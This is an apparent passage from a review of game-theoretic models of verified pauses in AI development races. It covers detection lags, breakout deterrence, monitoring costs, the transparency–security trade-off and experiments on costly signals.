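Much of the disagreement among the four works is about how much a state gives up by pausing. Let racing carry a 15 per cent chance of disaster, and let two level rivals compete for a prize of 1. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state keeps a joint pause if the disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If acceleration improves a country's chances by the same amount in the RAND model, the figure there is about 2.1. In the LessWrong post it is 5.7, because a state that builds alone is sure to finish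 first and a pause yields nothing, whereas the pausing states of Roussel and colleagues each keep an even chance of a safe win. In Tan's comparison no figure is high enough. (The four works measure from different zero points, so the figures are only roughly comparable.)

Other recent work reaches similarly varied conclusions. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish party. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find something like the suicide region among companies. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium,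 although mutual cooperation would bring the most growth.

In these models, a party can't tell from its rival's fear of disaster alone whether the rival will stop first or race harder. In Tan's model, that fear can make the rival more eager to lead if it thinks it is the more careful developer. Suppose it puts its own chance of building safe AGI at 0.8 and everyone else's at 0.7. With D = 20, it gains an extra 0.1 × 20 = 2 by leading, and this gain grows the more it fears the disaster. Such a rival may still accept a joint pause, which would be safer than either developer's AGI.

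### Stopping when each side can see the other

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the time between one side's stopping and the other's finding out, which none of these four works does. It starts from remarks at Davos by the heads of two AI companies, who said they would favour a pause if everyone paused. The model has two firms, which could also be states. Each advances its technology at the same steady speed until it stops. Stopping is irreversible in the model because a firm that had given up its teams and infrastructure might find them too expensive to rebuild. A stopped firm keeps earning profits from what it has built, but those profits shrink as its rival advances.

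Until both firms have stopped advancing their technology, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits for good. The rate at which it strikes, called the hazard, depends only on the more advanced of the two technologies, so a firm gains no safety by stopping alone.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, the race ends by itself. Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.5 a year if it continues while its rival stands still, and the hazard starts at 0.1 a year and grows by about half each year. The two rates are equal after about four years. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will see this, find that continuing risks more than it gains, and stop too. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping, so neither continues past that point.

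Fudenberg and Koh prove that in every equilibrium the race ends no later than this point. It also can't end before the point at which a monopolist would stop. The firms stop either together at the latest possible point or one after the other before it. That latest point comes later when profits depend more heavily on who is ahead, and earlier when the hazard is higher.

### Stopping when the news arrives late

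Now suppose a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random detection lag. The news arrives at rate ω, so the average lag is 1/ω. Until it arrives, the firm can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

The main numerical example in the paper concerns two firms that have already passed the ceiling. The discount rate r is 0.1, the hazard λ is 1, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α = 0.5, and its rival's progress erodes them at rate β = 0.25. The unit of time is arbitrary, but it is easiest to think of it as a year and to measure everything in multiples of a firm's current annual profit. (The example breaks one condition that Fudenberg and Koh state for this setting, that r exceed α − β, but the values below are finite without it.)

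If both firms have stopped, each earns its current profit forever without danger, which is worth 1/r = 10. The analysis also requires three other values.

The race value is what a firm gets if neither ever stops. Its profits grow at α − β while time and danger discount them at r + λ, so it is worth

1/(r + λ − α + β) = 1/0.85 = 1.18.

The stop value is what a firm gets by stopping first beside a rival that stops as soon as it notices. Until then the firm's profits erode at rate β and the hazard continues. Afterwards, it collects ten times whatever annual profit it has left. This comes to

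(1 + ω/r)/(r + λ + β + ω),

which is 6/1.85 = 3.24 when ω is 0.5 and the average lag is two years. If the rival never stops, the same firm gets only 1/1.35 = 0.74.

The waiting value, which Fudenberg and Koh call the verification value, is what a firm gets by racing on beside a rival that has already stopped, and stopping once the news arrives. Its own profits grow at α in the meantime, so it is worth

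(1 + ω/r)/(r + λ − α + ω) = 6/1.1 = 5.45.

A firm that is sure its rival will reciprocate should stop first if the stop value exceeds the race value, which happens when ω is greater than rα/(λ − α + β). That threshold is 1/15 here, so an average lag under 15 years is short enough. If the rival takes longer to notice, racing for ever is an equilibrium in which disaster is certain, even though both firms would rather stop. The rival has to notice sooner when the gains from scaling are larger or the firms are more impatient. A greater hazard allows a longer lag, because it lowers the value of an endless race more than that of the short period in which a stopped firm waits for its rival to notice.

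Even with fast news, each firm would like the other to go first, since waiting is worth 5.45 and stopping first is worth 3.24. Fudenberg and Koh treat this as a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides lose by holding out until one gives way. The contest is short when detection is fast, because a firm then gains roughly 7.5/ω by outlasting its rival but loses about 7.5 for each year that both delay. Holding out for about one detection lag therefore cancels the whole gain. More generally, they prove that with sufficiently fast detection, the technology is expected to overshoot the ceiling by an amount of the same order as the lag.

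### A rival that may never stop

So far each firm has known that the other would follow it. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm is rational with probability p and otherwise "crazy", meaning that it never stops. A crazy firm behaves like the unwilling rival described earlier, though that rival may be rational.

There are two ways in which rational firms might still stop. They can stop together on a date that both expect. A firm that keeps to the date gets 10 if its rival is rational and 0.74 if it is crazy. A firm that secretly races on and waits for confirmation gets 5.45 if its rival is rational and has stopped, and 1.18 if it is crazy. Keeping to the date is worthwhile if

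10p + 0.74(1 − p) ≥ 5.45p + 1.18(1 − p).

The same belief threshold applies here, with R = 10, T = 5.45, P = 1.18 and S = 0.74. The odds p/(1 − p) must be at least 0.44/4.55, or about 0.096, so each firm must believe there is at least a roughly 9 per cent chance that its rival is rational.

Alternatively, one firm can stop first and hope that the other follows. It compares this gamble with racing for ever:

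3.24p + 0.74(1 − p) ≥ 1.18.

The odds must now be at least 0.44/2.07, or about 0.21, which is a probability of about 17 per cent. Stopping first requires more trust at this detection rate because the firm has to wait for its rival to notice, and a disaster may happen before then.

These thresholds divide the possible levels of trust into three zones. Below 9 per cent, every equilibrium is a race that goes on until disaster, even if both firms are rational. Between 9 and 17 per cent, rational firms can stop together if both expect it, but they can also race for ever because neither will stop first. Above 17 per cent, the chance of an endless race between rational firms is at most (0.21/odds)², where "odds" means the odds each firm gives that the other is rational. This is about 4 per cent if each firm thinks the other is as likely to be rational as not.

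### How faster detection can end a joint stop

In the example, better monitoring lowers only one of the two thresholds, the one for stopping first. The table shows the results of the same formulas for four detection lags.

| Average lag | Stop value | Waiting value | Confidence needed to stop together | Confidence needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2.19 | 4.12 | 6.9% | 30.1% |
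| 2 years | 3.24 | 5.45 | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 year | 4.68 | 6.88 | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| 6 months | 6.27 | 8.08 | 18.5% | 7.9% |

Faster detection helps a firm that stops first because its rival follows sooner. But it also helps a firm that keeps racing past an agreed stopping date to see what its rival does. If confirming that the rival has stopped takes four years, a firm that waits for confirmation will probably run into the disaster first. If it takes six months, waiting does the firm little harm and protects it against a rival that never stops. A rational rival can work this out too, so the agreed date fails.

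Suppose each firm puts the odds that its rival is rational at 0.09, a probability of about 8 per cent. If detection is slow, the two can stop together in equilibrium. Once the detection rate ω rises above about 0.43, so that news takes less than 2.3 years on average, each firm would rather wait for confirmation, and the joint stop is no longer an equilibrium. Neither firm yet benefits from stopping first, so every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile when ω reaches about 1.79, an average lag of under seven months. Between these two thresholds, the outcome is worse than under slow detection, even though monitoring has improved up to fourfold.

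The damage is limited to rivals that barely trust each other. In the example, two firms that each put the chance at 20 per cent could stop together at any of the four lags in the table, and at lags of two years or less, either would also be willing to stop first. If the chance is below about 5 per cent, even instant detection can't make stopping first worthwhile. Somewhere between those figures, a modest improvement in monitoring could do harm unless something else makes waiting unattractive. An agreement might do this by penalising any party that inspectors find still training after the agreed date, whatever the other party has done.

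All these percentages are very low, and they assume an extreme hazard of 1, which means a 63 per cent chance of disaster in the first year of racing. A racing firm's future is then worth so little that the firm gives up only 0.44 by stopping beside a rival that never stops. If the hazard is 0.6 and nothing else in the example changes, the lowest confidence at which rational firms can stop in either way rises from 9 to 38 per cent at a lag of two years. With a hazard below 0.5, each firm gains more by continuing than it risks, so it would race on even after seeing its rival stop.

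The example therefore shows that the trust two governments need in each other depends heavily on how dangerous they think racing is, and that changing the speed of detection can move the two thresholds in opposite directions. It doesn't show that 9 per cent confidence is all they need.

### Knowing how far the rival has got

Detection in this model reveals only whether a rival has stopped. Inspectors may also learn how capable the rival's systems are, which can make a race safer or more dangerous. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study a race in which each state starts with some level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety level. In the basic version, the winner causes a disaster with a probability of one minus its safety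 level.

When the states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart. The laggard then has little hope of winning and the leader has little need to hurry, so both compete less. If they instead find that they are nearly level, each cuts safety to get ahead.

Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Using an earlier model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had suggested that open information about capabilities is the most dangerous kind. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft of the same work, traced this result to the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees a win. Under that assumption, if a state values a safe loss at a tenth of a win, a leader whose capability is 0.09 above its rival's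 chooses a safety level of 0.1, which leaves a 90 per cent chance of disaster. That chance falls to 50 per cent with a lead of 0.45 and to zero with a lead of 0.9.

In a simulation by Emery and colleagues, open information was more dangerous than private information only when the decisiveness parameter was above 6. At 6, a state whose performance is 0.1 better than its rival's wins about 65 per cent of the time. In less decisive races, private information was more dangerous, because a state that doesn't know where it stands keeps taking risks in case the race is close, while one that knows it is well ahead or well behind sees little point in cutting corners.

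The draft suggests that the AI race will be more decisive if progress comes mainly from adding computing power to known methods, and less decisive if researchers don't know which algorithms will work. The model of Roussel and colleagues behaves similarly. When they double their measure of uncertainty about the technology, the C that two level rivals need to keep a joint pause falls from about 1.6 to 0.8.

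The states in these information models can't stop racing, so the results apply only indirectly to a pause, but they do bear on what an inspector should report. Two nearly level rivals in a decisive race may be safer if inspectors certify only that each side is keeping to the limit, not how advanced its systems are. If one side is far ahead, showing this to both could calm them. A party can't be sure beforehand which case it is in, so a rival willing to slow down may hesitate over disclosure even if it has nothing to hide.

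### What the models leave out

In most of these models, both sides agree on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh make the hazard a known function of technology, and Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same information and the same view of the risks. Real rivals may well disagree, and Roussel and colleagues say a better model should include, among other things, differing beliefs about the cost of losing control.

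The firms in *Racing to Ruin* also do not send costly signals or test each other with offers. They start with a fixed level of trust and learn about the rival only from news that it has stopped or from the continued absence of such news. The news is never false, whereas a real monitor could mistake a data centre that has changed its work for one that has closed.

*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that the danger ends the moment both firms stop, even though the systems they have already built would still exist. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh consider a risk that persists after the firms stop. Almost all the models have only two players, and each player acts as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium, and note that a government facing an election may not act in the country's long-run interest.

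The most serious limitation of *Racing to Ruin* as a model of a verified pause is that firms can't restart. A firm that stops first and finds its rival still racing can do nothing about it. A real developer could switch its cluster back on, so the model exaggerates the danger of stopping first. The same assumption makes the reward for a joint stop too secure. The value of 10 depends on both firms staying stopped for ever, and a firm that learns its rival has stopped can be sure it will stay stopped. If either side could resume, the firm would learn only that its rival had stopped for now. Fudenberg and Koh describe sustaining restraint over time as a different problem and leave it to future work.

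## Theory: when a verified pause holds

A rival that is willing to pause when it signs may later become unwilling. If B keeps buying chips or its researchers find more efficient methods, a secret project that would have taken two years when the pause began might later take six months. Once racing alone is worth more to B than the joint pause, B is an unwilling rival, even if its leaders' goals haven't changed.

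### What deters a breakout

A breakout is a return to frontier development, secret or open, by a party to the pause. Suppose A detects B's breakout in time with probability d, after which both race. B then expects dP + (1 − d)T from cheating and R from complying, so it complies if

d(T − P) ≥ T − R.

The right side is what B gains by cheating successfully, and the left side is what it loses if A catches it, weighted by the chance of being caught. With the earlier payoffs of R = 10, P = 4 and T = 12, the minimum d is 0.25. If T grows to 20, d must be at least 0.63, and if T grows to 40, at least 0.83. Monitoring that was good enough in the first year may therefore be too weak in the third. Penalties can lower the d required. If sanctions reduce a detected cheat's payoff by a further 8, a T of 20 requires a d of only 0.42.

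A has to detect a breakout early enough to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan cites Avenhaus and Canty's *Compliance Quantified* (1996) among the game-theoretic models of inspection that study timeliness alongside deterrence. For example, suppose B needs eight months to turn a breakout into a decisive lead, and inspectors who never miss anything visit every ten months on known dates. B can start the day after a visit and finish before the next one, so the inspections deter nothing. Visits every seven months would always catch the breakout before B finished. If the inspectors instead come unannounced at random times, averaging one visit every ten months, they catch B in time with probability 1 − e^(−0.8), or about 0.55. That is enough to deter B when T is 12 but not when T is 20.

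### How a pause uses up the time to respond

In Gan's model, the time available for a response depends on the technology. The model has a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. Gan takes a few target figures, including that lag and the danger of racing, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose Plan A proposes a verified pause between the United States and China. Gan assumes most of the other inputs or fits them to these targets.

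The follower advances in two ways. Its own research moves it forward at speed a. It also learns from the leader's work, which Gan calls diffusion, and this closes a fraction δ of the capability gap G each month. If the leader halts, the follower keeps gaining, but diffusion fades as the gap closes and there is less left to learn. With a constant a, the follower draws level after

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

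months. When diffusion initially contributes about four times as much as the follower's own research, this is twice the original lead. A leader six months ahead could halt for about a year before the follower caught up. Gan's main version lets research speed up over time and fits the follower to the same 12-month catch-up, which implies that 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from diffusion.

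If both countries pause, the gap stays fixed, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months but has diminishing returns for research, so research capacity doubles every year. A secret project started at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. One started a year later needs 8.6 months, and one started after two years needs 5.7.

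The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. If the leader can restart at once, discovering an early breakout after ten months still leaves the leader two months ahead. The same delay is too long if the breakout begins in month 12. An inspector comparing the two countries' best systems would see no change between the early months and month 12, because the follower's new advantage is in unused research capacity. This differs from Fearon's rising state, whose growing strength both sides can see.

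### The price of deterrence

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. In the notation used earlier, Gan's example has T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0 and S = 0.6, so both countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Gan derives these payoffs from simpler assumptions. Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and expects half of that control unless one country breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Pausing reduces a country's payoff by 0.2, and developing reduces it by 0.8. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that breaks out.

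The leader proposes a monitoring level, m, the average number of findings per month that monitors would make if a country were cheating. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring and then decide, without seeing each other's choice, whether to pause or advance in secret. If only one country cheats and monitors catch it within the response window, the other can restart, and will, because the resulting race is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth only 0.6. If nobody discovers the cheating in time, the cheating country's breakout is final.

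The deterrence condition sets a minimum for m. The chance of catching a cheat must be at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent. Over a window of w months that chance is 1 − e^(−mw), so m must be at least 0.383/w. With a 12-month window, the minimum is about 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, monitors would take 31 months on average to detect cheating.

Monitoring also has a maximum, because neither country will spend more on it than it gains by avoiding the race. That gain is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. Gan sets the cost at 27m for each country, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The minimum reaches this maximum when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. In the example, the window shrinks to this length 18.9 months into the pause. By month 24, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would still be technically possible, but paying for it would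 leave each country with 0.70, less than the 1.0 it gets from racing.

| Change to Gan's example | Catch-up time needed, in months | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
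| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | never |

Matched safety research makes the joint pause safer. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, the research cuts the chance of catastrophe by 32 per cent. Applying that cut to the example lowers the risk under a joint pause from 10 to 6.8 per cent and raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less incentive to cheat and will pay more for monitoring.

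In the half-cost case, the game stops applying at 31.8 months because a secret project would no longer catch up before the planned 36-month pause ends. This doesn't mean cooperation breaks down at that point. When monitoring costs twice as much, the countries can't sustain an agreement even at the start, because the catch-up time of 12 months is shorter than the 13.79 months they need.

Growth in computing power causes the whole decline, so a pause that also froze both countries' chip stocks would keep the window constant in this model. Without a freeze, negotiators could plan for the decline by requiring faster detection each year or scheduling an earlier restart.

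### How much the dates depend on their inputs

Gan's dates come from a scenario and are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The follower's lag and catch-up time are judgements from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control.

The deterrence standard is also lenient. At the minimum level of monitoring, a breakout would succeed 68 per cent of the time, and the follower is deterred only because it does well under the pause and badly if caught. A government unsure of its rival's payoffs might want breakouts to fail nine times in ten. With a 12-month window, this would take 0.19 findings a month, six times the minimum, and each country would lose 5.2 in return for a gain of 1.5.

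A verified pause can be hard to sustain if racing seems either too dangerous or not dangerous enough. The example puts the chance of catastrophe in a joint race at 40 per cent, but the scenario's figure is 80. At 80 per cent, restarting would recover only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 of strategic value for the leader and add 0.6 to its development costs. The leader would rather let the follower win, and the follower knows this, so monitoring does not deter the follower from breaking the pause. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable. The threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation is supportable from then until month 10.4. When Gan lowers the risk of catastrophe in a race to 28 per cent, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little by cooperating that the agreement is supportable for only 0.1 months at the original monitoring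 cost.

A rival's fear of catastrophe is therefore ambiguous evidence. It makes the rival more likely to want a pause, but it can also make the rival less likely to respond to a breakout, which weakens the other side's reason to comply.

Closely matched rivals have less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, still six months behind but relying only on its own research, catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither side would pay for that at the original cost, but an agreement could start at half the cost. If the two are also equal in capability, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead, so the outcome depends on how large a lead is decisive. If a decisive lead takes the equivalent of a year's progress at full speed from the start of the scenario, cooperation is supportable until month 12.4, but if six months' worth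 is enough, cooperation is never supportable.

Gan also assumes that the leader suffers a strategic defeat once the follower passes the frozen frontier, which may make the agreement look more fragile than it is. In the simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats still completes the most advanced system first, in month 39.6. How soon the follower passes the frontier matters most if a temporary lead is itself decisive, for example because the follower can use its system to disable the leader's.

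### What inspectors learn besides compliance

For Gan, the only downside of monitoring is the resources it takes. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat the budget for inspectors as negligible and focus instead on how inspection reveals things a rival can exploit. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

In their model, B can work on a new weapon while A watches for it. Each period of secret work costs B k and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, A detects it with probability τ, which B can raise by admitting inspectors. Let V be the extra value that a deal creates compared with no deal, and G what B would gain from having the weapon. Leaving out discounting, B can be kept from cheating if

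(λ + τ(1 − λ))V ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the largest reward A can offer B for complying, times the chance that B loses it by cheating. The right side is what B expects to gain from a period of secret work. With invented values of λ = 0.1, V = 5, G = 20 and k = 0.5, τ must be at least 0.22, or at least 0.44 if the weapon is worth 30 to B. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

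The security requirement sets a maximum for τ. If inspectors learn so much about B's forces that A would do better by attacking or building up its own arms than by keeping the deal, B can't safely let them in. Suppose that happens once τ exceeds 0.3. If the weapon is worth 20 to B, inspections with τ between 0.22 and 0.3 satisfy both sides. If it is worth 30, no level of inspection does, so there is no deal even though both would prefer one. In that case, A can infer little about whether B wants to cheat from B's refusal to admit inspectors.

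Coe and Vaynman find that without the trade-off, a deal is always possible, however tempting the weapon and however slow A's response. If A could see everything, B's cheating would leave A no worse off than having no deal, while keeping the deal would save both sides the cost of an arms race. In Gan's model, countries lose their agreement as the window shrinks because they have to pay for better monitoring, whereas in Coe and Vaynman's model monitoring is free and does harm only if it exposes secrets. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of the trade-off in arms races that make up almost two fifths of world arming over the past 200 years.

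How severe the trade-off is depends on what else is near the thing that inspectors need to see. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, which would involve a few large plants, with a ban on turning it into weapons, which might require access to many military bases. By the same reasoning, a limit on very large training runs at commercial data centres should be easier to verify safely than a limit on research methods, which might require access to a laboratory's code. Inspectors at data centres could still learn where the best targets for an attack are, or steal the trained model.

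Adding the harm from exposure to Gan's example would shorten the agreement. If that harm were half the resource cost of monitoring for each country, the critical window would rise to 10.3 months and cooperation would stop being supportable before month six. Theft would also speed up diffusion, which would directly shorten the leader's window.

The trade-off can change with politics as well as technology. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty from leadership transitions or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible. So a new government in a rival country may be a reason to make an offer, even though it makes the rival's old promises less informative.

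### When one breakout ends the game

The standard explanation for cooperation without an enforcer is that the parties will meet again. Suppose B earns R in every round of a joint pause, but if it cheats once, it earns T in that round and P in every later one. B will comply if the weight it puts on the next round, relative to the present one, is at least (T − R)/(T − P), or 0.25 when T is 12. This assumes that there are later rounds in which A can punish B. A can't do so if a breakout gives B a lead that grows by itself until nobody can challenge it. Each party can also foresee that the other will face this temptation at some point, so both have a reason to cheat first.

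A late breakout is also final in Gan's model, and the countries meet only once. Compliance can still hold because the punishment comes before the breakout has succeeded. Finality alone therefore doesn't rule out cooperation, so this objection must depend on the size of the prize or the difficulty of detecting cheating. Both could be serious problems in an AI race. If winning is worth 100 to B in the deterrence condition above, A must catch a breakout in time with probability 0.94. Monitors may also struggle to tell a project that improves AI capabilities from permitted safety research, especially if researchers find a method that needs far less computing power than inspectors expect.

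One reply is to keep each step small and reversible. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop the assumption from their earlier paper that a firm can't restart. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises at speed g. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold. Pacing means advancing together at speed g.

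A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as an effective hazard. If this hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can keep pacing indefinitely. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing regardless of the other firm's position is no longer an equilibrium. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Between them, pacing and racing are both equilibria, and in the pacing equilibrium each firm paces because it expects the other to race if it cheats.

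If a firm can hide its progress for a time L before deploying it, a cheat can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. Pacing between the two limits is then sustainable only if L is short enough. With the same profit values and a discount rate of 3, Fudenberg and Koh's formula allows a lag of about 0.09 time units at a constant hazard of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9. Pacing is therefore easier to sustain in their model when the race is more dangerous, whereas in Gan's model extreme danger can undermine the threat to restart. The results differ because a successful cheat in Gan's model wins strategic control, while a firm that gets ahead in Fudenberg and Koh's model only earns more. Their result supports small steps as a remedy if a lead gained in secret during one step isn't decisive.

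Hardware could slow a breakout. In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose fitting AI chips with a processor that can produce verifiable claims about how the chip has been and will be used. Governments could use such chips to check one another's conduct or to enforce an agreed set of rules. A party planning a breakout would then have to tamper with its chips or secretly stockpile ordinary ones. Aarne and Petrie argue that such comprehensive agreements could be stable under reasonable parameters, but they list their model's simple utilities and binary choices and outcomes among its limitations.

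How much the hardware helps depends on how many chips a cheat needs. Aarne and Petrie calculate that inspectors who closely examine one in every thousand new chips have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. By the same formula, the chance of catching a batch of ten is 1 per cent. Training a new frontier model takes many chips, so sampling could deter a cheat from trying it. But a single compromised chip may be enough to smuggle an existing model out of the system.

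Slowing the follower's research also lengthens the response window. In Gan's simulation, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises the initial catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months, and halving diffusion raises it to 14.9 months. Better security against theft may therefore give the leader more time than export controls on chips.

A side can also threaten a cheat with something worse than a race. Fudenberg and Koh note that *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) outlines how the United States and China might sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. In the deterrence condition, such a threat lowers the cheat's payoff after detection. If sabotage reduces that payoff from 4 to −4 and T is 12, the required d falls from 0.25 to 0.125. A sabotage threat can also work when the cheat is too far ahead for the other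 side to catch up by racing.

But a state that threatens sabotage still has to discover the project, locate it and be willing to risk war with a nuclear power. Technological advances can also make deterrence temporary, a point for which Gan cites Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), and a cheat might use its new system to defend its data centres. Sabotage also worsens the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspectors who confirm what a data centre is doing also confirm that it is worth attacking. A party that expects sabotage therefore has more reason to refuse inspectors or disperse its chips. And if sabotage is easy and carries little risk, a state may use it against a rival that is complying.

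### Detecting a breakout and detecting a stop

In Gan's model, faster detection at a given price always helps. Monitors look for a secret advance, and the sooner they find one, the less a country can gain by cheating. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, Fudenberg and Koh found that faster detection could prevent two distrustful rivals from stopping together.

The results differ because the monitors detect different things. In *Racing to Ruin*, they detect that a firm has stopped, so a firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped may wait for that news instead of stopping on the agreed date. In Gan's model, both countries accept monitoring before they choose, and monitors look for continued work, so a country that keeps working to see what the other does is already committing a violation. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* supports this explanation, because when Fudenberg and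 Koh model the discovery of hidden progress, a shorter delay in discovering it never makes pacing harder to sustain.

Faster monitoring could therefore make it harder for distrustful rivals to begin a pause and easier for them to keep one. Both results depend on monitors that never raise a false alarm. If a monitor wrongly reported a breakout, the other side might restart and begin the race that both had paused to avoid. Gan says that false findings could make cooperation harder.

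### Whether the laggard should stop first

If neither side wants to stop first, the laggard arguably should. Even with almost no chance of winning, a laggard that keeps racing puts pressure on the leader to neglect safety. If the leader can see that the laggard has stopped, it can slow down without losing.

Suppose winning is worth 10 to the laggard, losing to the leader is worth 1 and a disaster is worth −5. If the laggard races, the chance of disaster is 30 per cent. If it stops and the leader slows down in response, the chance falls to 10 per cent, but the leader is certain to win if there is no disaster. Stopping is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 to the laggard. Racing is worth less than this if the laggard has less than about a 19 per cent chance of winning when there is no disaster. But if the laggard thinks the leader's victory would be as bad as a disaster, stopping is worth −5, and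 it should race even with a very small chance of winning.

This works only if the leader responds. The leader must believe that slowing down reduces the danger and be able to tell whether the laggard has resumed in time to react. Reacting in time is easier than if the leader had stopped first, since a laggard that breaks its promise still has the whole gap to close. A sudden jump in capability could remove that protection. A short delay might also do little for safety.

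In other models, the leader slows down first. In the work of Roussel and colleagues described earlier, the leader pauses and the laggard races when fear is within a certain range. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it draws level, while the leader may slow down and let it catch up. The laggard has no reason to stop in that model, because only the more advanced firm's technology creates danger. The case for stopping first is therefore strongest for a laggard that can't win even against a cautious leader but can still frighten the leader into hurrying.

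Such a laggard also gives up little by stopping, which makes its pause weak evidence of willingness.

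## Experiments and surveys: how people read costly signals and offers

The models so far assume that when B does something an unwilling rival would avoid, A notices and raises its estimate that B is willing. Experimenters can test whether people do this by secretly assigning a player's preferences, which nobody can do with a government, and seeing what other players conclude from that player's behaviour. The experiments below concern territorial threats, troop movements, the Iran nuclear deal and abstract games played for money, so applying their results to an AI pause is an extrapolation.

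### Senders understand costly signals better than receivers do

Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, ran signalling games for money, some over the internet and some in a laboratory with participants from MIT. Senders could back a threat by paying a sunk cost of 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. In theory, only resolved senders would pay this, so receivers should have believed paid threats and treated free ones as bluffs. As Quek later summarised the results, senders behaved roughly as predicted, in that those with high resolve were more likely to pay. But receivers were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid. Free threats deterred 51 per cent of receivers online and 56 per cent in the laboratory.

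In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek then varied the size and kind of the cost. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read that Country X was threatening Country Z with war over territory. Each read about one of the four kinds of cost described earlier, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). These were the average ratings for each group of about 140 people.

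| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Compared with a free threat, a high sunk cost raised the average rating by 0.85 points and a high tied-hands cost by 0.46. The rise of 0.35 for installment costs could easily be chance (p = 0.147), and Quek suggests that people discount costs the sender has yet to pay. For every kind except reducible costs, people found a threat that cost 2 no more believable than a free one. Quek connects this with Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can reveal that the sender isn't resolved enough to send a bigger one. The respondents had seen the whole scale, so they knew X could have paid more.

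This may also explain why receivers in the 2016 games ignored a cost of 2. People seem to respond to how large a cost looks, without working out whether a bluffer would have accepted it. If governments do the same, a three-month hold might fail to impress a rival who knows it could have lasted a year, even if an unwilling developer could never have tolerated three months.

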